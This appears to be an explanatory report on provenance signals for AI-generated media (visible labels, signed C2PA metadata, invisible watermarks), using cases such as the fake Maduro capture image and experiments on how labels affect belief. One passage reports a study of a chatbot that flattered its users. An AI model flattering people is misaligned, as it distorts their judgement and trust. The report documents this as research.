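# Visible labels, signed metadata and invisible watermarks: how each changes trust in online media

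## What provenance signals say, and what trusting them means

A provenance signal is a mark or record that shows how a piece of media was made or where it came from. Companies that run AI generators add these signals to the images, video and sound their tools produce, and some camera makers and news organisations add them to photographs. People can read visible labels such as "AI-generated" themselves, but they need software to read signed metadata or detect invisible watermarks. Synthetic pictures (those that an AI tool made or substantially altered) are often hard to tell from photographs, and technology companies and lawmakers promote all three kinds of signal as aids to trust in online media.

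### One image, from generator to feed

On 3 January 2026 Donald Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the US government had released a picture of Maduro in custody, an image began to circulate that showed him on an airfield between two escorts in US Drug Enforcement Administration gear. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, reports that an analyst traced the image to Ian Weber, an X user and self-described "AI video art enthusiast", who wrote two days later that he had made it with AI. By then, one Facebook post of the picture, by the activist Benny Johnson, had been shared thousands of times; PolitiFact counted 14,000 shares.

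The image came from one of Google's AI tools, which write an invisible watermark called SynthID into pictures as they generate them. Some of these tools also attach signed metadata. Google began attaching it to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in November 2025, according to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). The Gemini app also put a visible mark on the images it made. Neither PolitiFact nor the European Broadcasting Union, which investigated the same picture, records which Google tool Weber used or whether the original file carried any signal besides the watermark.

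People then copied the image. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes the version that spread most widely early on, which looked like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker along the bottom. Photographing a screen creates a new file without the original's metadata, and cropping can remove a mark in the corner. The watermark survived better because it is part of the picture itself. EBU's fact-checkers found it in a clearer copy, though only in small areas, probably because somebody had added grain and a date stamp. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran several versions through Google's reverse image search, which found no watermark in some of them.

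The watermark was invisible, so unless Johnson or Facebook had added a notice, a person scrolling past that post saw only a picture and a caption. The public learned about the watermark because fact-checkers found clean copies of the picture, ran them through Google's software and published the result.

### The three signals

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as text under a post, a logo in the corner of a picture or a spoken announcement in a recording. The generator, the person who posts the item or the platform may add it. People need no special software to read a label, and very often they need none to crop it out or paste it onto a picture where it does not belong.

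Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits that travels with the file. Its digital signature lets software detect later tampering with either the record or the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and apps show this metadata to users as Content Credentials.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that is too slight for people to notice but that a matching detector can find. It usually holds little information, sometimes just a reference number for a fuller record stored elsewhere.

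Some companies use both signed metadata and invisible watermarks because the two fail in different circumstances. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that images from its tools would carry a SynthID watermark alongside the C2PA metadata it had been adding since 2024. Metadata can record how someone made an image and with what tool, but uploading, resizing or screenshotting the image can remove it. A watermark holds less information but tends to survive more of these changes.

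### Origin, authenticity and veracity

People who ask whether a picture is real may be asking about its origin, authenticity or veracity. Origin is how someone made the picture, whether with a camera, a generator or some mixture. Authenticity is whether the event it shows took place. Veracity is whether the claim that accompanies it is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, argues that C2PA offers evidence of a file's history but no proof that what the file depicts is truthful.

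C2PA's explainer uses "authenticity" in its glossary for facts that cryptography can show have not been tampered with. By that definition, a wholly invented scene can have an authentic record as long as the record is intact. A reader who sees the word beside a news photograph will probably take it to mean that the pictured event happened.

Weber's picture shows that the answers can differ. An AI tool made it, and the scene on the airfield was invented. Yet a post that used it to illustrate the sentence "US forces have captured Maduro" made a true claim, while the caption "first photo of Maduro in custody" made a false one. If a newspaper had printed the picture beside an accurate report and labeled it an AI illustration, the label would have been correct and the report would still have been true.

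A real photograph with a false caption creates the opposite problem. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of all these techniques, gives the example of an image of a past catastrophe presented as current. The photograph is real, so an AI label would be wrong, but the absence of one doesn't show that the caption is true. Signed metadata might expose the false caption if it included the date and the reader compared that date with the caption. Without the date, a notice that a camera took the picture would, if anything, make the caption more convincing.

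The hardest cases are edited photographs of real events. On 29 April 2026 John Swinney, Scotland's First Minister, posted a photograph of himself in front of a crowd of supporters and a bright digital billboard. The lettering on some placards was garbled and a few bodies seemed to merge. At least two dozen users questioned the picture, and some asked whether AI had made it. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* compared it with press agency photographs from the same event, in which the billboard is darker and the placards are legible. Swinney's party, the SNP, replied that it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". It did not answer the question about AI. The event happened and the people were there, but the edit changed the billboard and, it seems, much around it that nobody meant to change.

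A yes-or-no label doesn't fit such a picture well. Labelling it "AI-generated" would suggest that the rally was invented, while leaving it unlabelled would suggest that the camera recorded every detail. Young and colleagues recommend that software show where in the frame an edit occurred, together with a small copy of the original, so that people can judge whether the edit matters. A detector's answer may also depend on the size of the edit. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that minor alterations might carry no detectable watermark.

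All three signals are therefore mainly evidence of origin. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, notes that a label can convey how an image was made but not why somebody made it. OpenAI says that a positive result from its public checking tool, which looks for OpenAI's own watermark and metadata, does not confirm that an image is accurate or appears in the right context. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes judging each method by the claim it can support, which is a sensible rule for readers too. Origin almost never settles veracity, but it sometimes settles authenticity. For example, a picture that came entirely out of a generator cannot be a recording of the event it shows.

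### Belief in the item, trust in the source, and discernment

Belief in an item is different from source trust, which is trust in the outlet or account that publishes it. Someone who learns that Weber's picture is synthetic will stop believing the picture, but may or may not think less of Benny Johnson for posting it or of Facebook for carrying it. A study that measures only one of these reactions therefore cannot be used as evidence of the other.

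If a well-known newspaper attaches signed metadata to a photograph, a reader whose software checks the signature can be confident that the photograph came from that newspaper and that nobody has altered it since. But as Young and colleagues state, validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A signature from an outlet that a reader despises could well lower their belief in a genuine picture.

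People can become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Discernment measures this ability as the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. In an invented example, people believe 70% of real news photographs and 50% of fakes, a gap of 20 points. If warnings lower those figures to 50% and 30%, people fall for fewer fakes, but the gap is still 20 points because belief in real photographs has fallen just as much. A signal that lowered belief in fakes to 30% but left belief in real photographs at 70% would double the gap.

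Two pictures of the US senator Mitch McConnell, a few days apart in July 2026, show why the distinction between suspicion and discernment matters. One appeared to show him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reported that a detection tool had found a SynthID watermark pointing to OpenAI's tools. The other, released on 12 July, showed McConnell in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. X users claimed that it was also AI-generated, or that it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no earlier appearance of the photograph online, and several forensics experts saw no evidence of AI generation. A person who dismissed both pictures was right about the life-support image but wrong about the one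 with Chao, and had become more suspicious without getting better at telling real pictures from fake ones.

### How far a signal should move belief

For a reader who wants to know whether an image is synthetic, the value of a signal follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

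The odds are the probability that the image is synthetic divided by the probability that it is real. Prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the signal, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the share of synthetic images that carry the signal divided by the share of real images that carry it.

In an invented example, a label appears on 30% of synthetic images and 1% of real ones, so the likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 1 = 30. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that an image is synthetic has prior odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. If the image has the label, multiplying by 30 gives posterior odds of 20, a probability of 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such images, 400 are synthetic and 120 of those have the label, while 600 are real and 6 of those have it, so 120 of the 126 labelled images are synthetic.

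The label's coverage, the share of synthetic images that carry it, is 30% in this example. Halving the coverage to 15% weakens the label only modestly as evidence, since a reader who sees it still arrives at 91%. Mistakes on real images weaken it more. If the label fell on 5% of real images instead of 1%, the ratio would drop to 6 and the reader would end at 80%. Such mistakes are a current concern. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who begins at 5%, perhaps because the picture comes from a careful news agency, gets only to about 61% with the original label.

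The result applies only to the image's origin. To apply the rule to the accompanying claim, a reader would need to know how much more often the label appears beside false claims than beside true ones. If honest and dishonest posters were equally likely to use AI illustrations and equally likely to label them, that ratio would be 1, and the label should not change the reader's belief in the claim. The formula describes how a careful reasoner would use known frequencies. Few people scrolling through a feed know them, and experiments are needed to show how people respond to labels in practice.

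### Signals for people and signals for machines

People can reason from a provenance signal only if it reaches them. In August 2026, Google gave Gemini users a setting that removes the visible mark from the images, video and music they generate. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* reports that SynthID and the C2PA metadata stay in the file either way, and that the setting does not appear in countries whose laws require a visible mark. The setting changes little for detectors, but it removes the evidence of origin for anyone who sees the picture in a feed that displays neither hidden signal.

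A visible label directly affects what people believe as soon as they notice it. So does a forged one, and Young and colleagues worry that people will take visible marks at face value and skip the more reliable check. Signed metadata and invisible watermarks affect only people who check for them, and only through what software reports. In Gemini, users check a picture by uploading it and asking about it. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents a standalone site, which Google announced in October 2026, as a way to check content from Google's tools and those of its partners. To use it, people still have to doubt the content and decide to check it.

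Few people seem to check for watermarks. By May 2026 Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, while people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, according to figures in IT Brief. That is roughly one check for every 2,000 watermarked items, though the two counts cover different periods. People who do check depend on the software's answer. When The Intercept (2026) repeatedly submitted one doctored photograph to Gemini in January, the chatbot first reported that it contained Google's watermark, then on the third try reported that Google's AI had not made the image.

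## What a visible AI label does to belief in the item it marks

Many supporters of visible AI labels hope that the labels will do more than tell people where an item came from: they want people to fall for fewer fakes. That hope rests on an argument with three steps:

1. People who see the item read the label.
2. They update their belief about the item's origin.
3. Knowing the origin, they judge the accompanying claim better, which means that they believe false claims less without also losing belief in true ones.

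The first two steps are enough for someone who wants labels only for openness, but using labels to defend against misinformation also requires the third.

In most experiments, researchers put the label where participants will probably see it and assume that they read it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner directly under a single image, and some participants still wrote afterwards that they had missed it at first. The effects below come from people who had a good chance of reading the label, and would probably be smaller in a crowded feed.

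### Whether people accept what the label says about origin

Most people who read a label believe it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a public policy. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author, compared with 31% of those given no label. Another 39% of the unlabeled group thought a human had written it, and the rest were unsure.

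People learn less about where content came from when its label is ambiguous than when it is clear. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, participants rated how certain they were about the tool behind a piece of content. The average was 2.12 without a label, 3.63 with an ambiguous label and 5.67 with a clear one. Their trust in the source, measured by ratings of its professionalism and credibility, barely changed.

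People tend to weigh a warning about a video against what they see. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Some participants were warned beforehand that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Between 60% and 82% of the warned participants who watched the fake agreed that it was one. Most justified this by pointing to the video itself, for example to visual flaws, and only a minority mentioned the warning.

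Clark and Lewandowsky also put the warning on a genuine video. In their second experiment, viewers who read it were more likely to call the video fake than viewers who read only a general notice that deepfakes exist. In the third experiment, the false warning made no clear difference. So people sometimes believe a wrong label, but less reliably than a correct one.

### False claims with AI-generated images

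Wittenberg and colleagues tested how a label affects belief in a post's claims. They collected posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading, and showed each participant one post, with or without a label. After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

The first experiment, in October 2023, tested several labels on 3,223 American participants. "AI-generated" is a process label because it describes how the image was made. "False", which cited a review by independent fact-checkers, is a harm label because it warns that the item may deceive. "Manipulated" falls between the two because it describes a process that people associate with deception.

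The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the claims by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person believes a claim more than 50% of the unlabelled group do, but after a drop of 0.14 that falls to 44%, and after a drop of 0.27 to 39%. These effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI label, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a drop of 0.03 to a drop of 0.24. "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-generated" by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" was not statistically significant.

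In December 2023 the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,356 people. Each label mentioned AI, mentioned editing in general, warned that the image "could mislead people", or combined the warning with one of the two descriptions. Mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and the warning lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered belief by 0.34 compared with no label, but neither message strengthened the other's effect.

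Every image in both experiments was misleading, so the results cannot show whether labels help people tell true items from misleading ones. Testing that would require labeling true items as well.

### True claims lose belief too

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on headlines in two experiments, run in 2023 and 2024, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Some were written by humans and others were ChatGPT's versions of the same stories, and the researchers varied which ones carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". Participants rated either the accuracy of the headlines or their willingness to share them.

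The AI label lowered belief ratings for headlines by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label's effect was about the same for headlines written by humans and by ChatGPT. It was also about the same for true and false headlines, so readers' ability to tell them apart changed little.

The main objection to AI labels is that readers treat a statement about origin as a verdict on truth, and so believe true content less when it carries a label. Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments reported that, on average, every label, including "AI-generated", had at least somewhat helped them tell whether the content was true. "Verdict" may be too strong, since Altay and Gilardi's participants treated "AI-generated" as a mark against a headline but clearly distinguished it from "False".

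The same penalty appears in a nationally representative sample. Most of these studies recruit volunteers from online panels, but *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a British panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. The study did not include a false version of the article, so it could not measure discernment.

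Labels may also affect how much people learn. Long (2025) showed 1,500 US adults four real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and told some of them that AI had helped make the posts. According to *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), which summarises the experiment, a notice shown with the message made it less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information. Participants who found out about the use of AI only afterwards thought considerably less of the source. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures.

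One experiment found a worse result than an equal penalty. In *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Journal of Science Communication, 2026), Lin and Zhang asked 433 people to rate eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four gave correct information about food or health, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly chose some posts to carry a red notice at the top, warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

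The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.209 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. Lin and Zhang report a coefficient of −0.922 for false posts. If this is the interaction term, as it appears to be, the label raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points and narrowed the credibility gap between true and false posts by roughly 0.9 points, a very large effect compared with others in this field.

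Lin and Zhang suggest that their participants thought of AI as objective, which made false claims sound factual, but also as cold, which made good explanations less convincing. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in Western countries. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI penalised the correct posts more heavily, but the experiment did not test the rest of this explanation.

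The result could also have arisen if the red notice merely made people less sure of their own judgement, because their ratings would then have drifted towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had picked false posts that a pilot group rated between 1.5 and 2.5, and true posts that it rated above 3.5, so this drift would have raised the ratings of false posts and lowered those of true ones. The study used only four posts of each kind, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

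Whether readers are wrong to believe true content less when it carries an AI label depends on what they know. Someone who has read a lot of careless AI text may reasonably expect the label to appear more often beside false claims, which justifies some loss of belief. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the label appeared equally often on true and false headlines, so it carried no information about accuracy, but participants could not have known this. The loss of belief harms publishers who use AI carefully and readers who end up doubting something true.

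### Persuasion and lingering influence

People can judge an item less accurate without changing their minds about its subject. Gallegos and colleagues ran their survey experiment on 1 and 2 July 2024. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading an argument for it by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, such as paying college athletes, so that the arguments could change participants' minds.

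Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise differed by only 0.11 points between the group with the AI label and the unlabelled group, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label may therefore have removed up to about a fifth of the persuasion, but probably no more. Ratings of accuracy and intentions to share did not differ significantly between the groups. The result held when the researchers left out people who had not believed the label. Older participants were a partial exception, as they responded less well to an argument labelled as coming from AI than to the same argument labelled as coming from a human expert.

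Wang and colleagues found a similar split within one sample. Their label made the article seem less accurate and slightly reduced people's interest in the policy, but support for the policy changed by only 0.022 points on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These results are less damaging to labels than they may look. An argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in theirs, so participants who ignored the label were not making an obvious mistake. The results are still evidence that labels would not weaken a large-scale campaign of AI-written persuasion, especially one that sticks to accurate facts.

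Relying on a video that one knows to be fake is harder to defend. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, with 175 Americans, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Control participants watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 to 3, where 0 meant "impossible to say".

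The control group averaged −0.40. The group that watched the deepfake after reading that it was fake averaged 0.87, and 53% of them judged Carter guilty because of what the video contained, compared with 12% of the control group. They also thought him less suitable for public office.

The later experiments included people who saw the deepfake without a warning, so it is possible to measure the warning's effect. The second experiment, with 275 participants, used the same video as the first. The third, with 223 participants in Britain, used a new video in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat.

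| Viewers of the deepfake who judged the person guilty because of the video | No warning | Warned that this video was fake |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (the bribe) | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Third experiment (the meat) | 87.5% | 56.0% |

The warning had a large effect, but about half of viewers still relied on the fake. Disbelief in the warning does not explain this, because between 45% and 54% of participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake relied on it anyway.

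A weakness in the study's design may explain some of this. Carter is fictional, so participants had to imagine that he exists while treating a video of him as fake. Some may have answered according to the story they had watched. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though no participants mentioned such confusion in their written explanations.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) also used a fictional case in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, but with many more people and a control group that saw no video. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run accident. Most of them then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning on screen for at least five seconds reduced the politician's perceived guilt, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier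 than the control group did.

In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the video's effect, compared with an unwarned group that heard her introduced as a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the video gives people a culprit for an unexplained event, and that a warning removes that explanation without offering another. Psychologists have long observed that false claims also keep influencing people after ordinary corrections, and call this the continued influence effect.

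The effect may extend to real politics. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study published in Communication Research in which deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from measuring different things. Labels have the largest effect on beliefs about an item's origin, as the jump from 31% to 94.6% in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment illustrates. They have less effect on belief in what the item shows or claims. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, labels as a group lowered the credibility of the image by 0.34 standard deviations and belief in the claim by 0.25. Labels hardly change attitudes to a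 policy. This ordering is expected, because people have reasons to believe a claim besides the picture next to it, and reasons to support a policy besides one article.

Warnings about chatbots follow a similar pattern. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Labels disclosing the flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed people.

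The medium probably matters too. A photograph is evidence that something happened, but it loses that value if AI generated it. A written argument does not depend on its author in the same way. A label should therefore reduce belief more when a claim rests on an image than when it rests on reasoning. The results of Wittenberg and colleagues and of Gallegos and colleagues fit that expectation, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies also differ in wording, topic and date, and neither tested the same claim in both forms.

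Wording may explain why Wang and colleagues found that a label lowered the perceived accuracy of a text about policy, while Gallegos and colleagues did not. Wang and colleagues' label named ChatGPT, whereas Gallegos and colleagues' label credited an "expert AI model". Gallegos and colleagues accept that the word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI. Few platforms would describe a generator as an expert, so their result is a poor guide to how a plain label affects perceived accuracy.

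Readers also make assumptions about what a label leaves out. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people, three groups read different definitions of "AI-generated" before they saw any headlines. One group read that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished its style. Another read that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and the third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. A fourth group saw the labels without a definition.

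The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points on a six-point scale when participants had no definition, and by 0.08 when they read that AI had done everything. It had no significant effect with either of the milder definitions. Without a definition, people seem to assume that AI did all the work unsupervised. This assumption is wrong for many news articles, and the label then misleads people about the article's origin, which it is supposed to explain.

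Familiarity with AI probably also influences the label's effect. Before the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. More than half of this group said they had heard at most a little about the technology. The researchers expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the damage. Their figures imply a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Most of the experiments described here date from 2022 to 2024. The penalty may have shrunk since then as people have grown used to AI, but only newer data could show whether it has.

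### Clearer wording and separate accuracy labels

Supporters of labelling can reply that these problems come from crude labels, but labels that say more precisely what AI did would solve them only in some cases. Altay and Gilardi's milder definitions removed the penalty, which is good evidence for such labels, but they did so by telling participants that AI had done relatively little. When AI has written the whole article, an exact label leaves the penalty in place, even if every sentence is true.

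More detailed labels can also lower trust. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) reports an experiment with 34 people in which those who saw detailed disclosures, covering matters such as human oversight and how to report errors, trusted the news less than those who saw a single line. The single line did not lower trust compared with no disclosure, but it could lead readers to search the text for signs of AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that the extent of AI's involvement made little difference to readers' answers on a trust questionnaire, though heavy involvement often led them to check more sources and subscribe less. The 34-person experiment is too small to settle whether longer explanations reassure readers, but it offers no evidence that they do.

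Details that bear on accuracy may preserve trust better than details about process. In an American experiment by Toff and Simon, cited by Altay and Gilardi, an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy, but listing the sources the AI had used removed much of that effect. Unlike a description of the editing process, a list of sources gives readers some reason to believe the article.

The other proposal is to keep the origin label and add a separate one about accuracy. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, recommends keeping the two separate because the origin label gives information about the source, while the accuracy label prompts people to evaluate the claim. The evidence for accuracy labels is fairly strong. When Altay and Gilardi put "False" on every false headline, ratings of those headlines fell by 9.33 points, while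 ratings of the unlabelled true headlines did not change significantly. The gap between true and false headlines therefore widened by about 9 points, an effect the AI label did not have.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI label with an indicator of how much of a text a system could verify. Readers' ratings separated true from false texts better with the indicator than with the plain label or no label. Some misconceptions still passed the system's check, and a reader who trusted the indicator would have been falsely reassured about those.

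Warning people that content is probably false does not fully remove its influence. Spearing and colleagues told viewers both that a video was a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false", but the accusation still affected their judgement of the politician.

Accuracy labels also require someone to find out what is true. In these experiments, the researchers already knew which headlines were false. A platform can add an origin label automatically when a generator has marked the file, but it cannot check a caption's accuracy that way. Lin and Zhang propose pairing the AI label with a notice that nobody has independently verified the information. This would need no fact-checker, but they have not tested it, and a notice that appears on true and false posts alike could easily lower belief in both.

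## What people infer when there is no label

Labels can also change how people judge items without them. Someone who knows that a platform labels AI-generated pictures may assume an unlabelled picture is real. If many people assume this and the platform fails to label many AI-generated pictures, its labels could make the unlabelled ones more convincing.

### Warnings on false headlines

Researchers first measured this side effect with fact-checks. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began labeling stories that fact-checkers had found to be false as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Checking a story takes much longer than inventing one, so many false stories were bound to go unlabeled. A reader who saw no label could not tell whether a story had passed a check or had never been checked.

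Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argued that even a careful reader should believe a headline without a warning more when other headlines carry warnings. This rise in belief is the implied truth effect. Their model applies Bayes' rule to the reader's initial belief that the headline is true, and to the reader's beliefs about how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and to have made a mistake. The missing warning is evidence that the headline is true only if fact-checkers examined it. The reader doesn't know whether they did, so the sensible response is to believe the headline somewhat more.

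The model also implies that fact-checkers could prevent this inference by marking the headlines they find true as well as those they find false. Readers could then tell that an unmarked headline has not been checked, and the missing mark should no longer affect their belief.

In July and August 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true. For one group, six of the twelve false headlines carried Facebook's warning. The warning lowered the ratings of those headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group's other headlines were rated 0.011 higher than the same headlines in a group that saw no warnings, and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

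In the second experiment, in February 2019, the researchers used a blunter warning and asked about sharing. They recruited 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online and showed them 32 headlines, again half of them true. One group saw the word "FALSE" stamped in red across 12 of the 16 false headlines. A second group saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. A control group saw no stamps.

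| Headlines that participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

With warnings alone, participants became more willing to share unstamped headlines, especially false ones. Adding the "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. Participants' accounts fit the model. When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% of participants said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones, compared with 16.0% when both stamps were used.

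Participants had some reason to find the unstamped headlines more credible. In the group with warnings alone, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for the whole set. But the same reasoning did harm by making the other four, which were false, seem more credible too.

### When a missing label is good evidence

The same arithmetic applies to AI labels. A missing label multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by the share of synthetic images without a label, divided by the share of real images without one:

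**posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − coverage) ÷ (1 − false-label rate)**

The false-label rate is the share of real images that wrongly carry the label. For the invented label used earlier, with 30% coverage and a 1% false-label rate, the multiplier is 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. If a reader gives an image a 40% chance of being synthetic and then sees that it has no label, the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.47, a probability of 32%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such images, 280 of the 400 synthetic ones and 594 of the 600 real ones have no label, so 280 of the 874 unlabelled images, or 32%, are synthetic.

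If the reader wrongly believes the label covers 90% of synthetic images, the multiplier becomes 0.10 ÷ 0.99 and the estimate drops to 6%. The reader then expects 40 synthetic images among the unlabelled ones, when there are 280.

Readers can therefore reasonably find a missing label slightly reassuring, as long as synthetic images are labelled more often than real ones. The risk is that they overestimate the share of synthetic images that platforms label, which is hard to judge because it differs between platforms. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit that posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, found the labelling inconsistent.

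The error is worse if people who want to deceive are the most likely to avoid labels. Suppose that 100 of the 400 synthetic images are deceptive and 300 are harmless illustrations or jokes. Labels still cover 30% of synthetic images, but they appear on 117 of the harmless ones and only 3 of the deceptive ones. Of the 874 unlabelled images, 97 are deceptive fakes, or 11.1%, compared with 10% of all 1,000 images. A missing label still makes an image less likely to be synthetic, but it makes the image slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake, so readers are wrong to feel safer without one. This happens because labelling has removed mostly harmless images from the unlabelled group.

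A missing AI label is also poor evidence that a caption is true, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Pennycook and colleagues noticed a similar problem with fact-checks, which usually target blatant fabrications. They warned that labelling these fabrications could make other misleading material, such as slanted accounts of real events, more believable.

### Tests of the implied authenticity effect

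In the implied authenticity effect, AI labels on some images make the others seem more likely to be real. It is the equivalent of the implied truth effect for AI labels. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the possibility and called it the "implied un-manipulated effect". Several experiments have since tested for it.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this effect on 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed genuine news photographs, and six showed images that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. After each post, participants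 rated whether the event shown had taken place.

Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This increase was about a fifth as large as the effect on labelled images, whereas in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments the effect on unlabelled items was about a third as large.

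On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain was 0.024 for genuine photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not. The difference between the two gains was not significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their study was too small to settle whether they differ. This matters because critics of labelling fear that fakes will gain along with genuine photographs, for which a gain is welcome.

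Three of the nine unlabelled images were AI images, so an unlabelled image had a 33% chance of being fake or altered, compared with 50% across the full set. Someone who knew this would have become noticeably more trusting of unlabelled images. Participants' trust shifted only slightly on average, perhaps because they judged mainly by what they saw in the pictures or did not know how many labels were missing.

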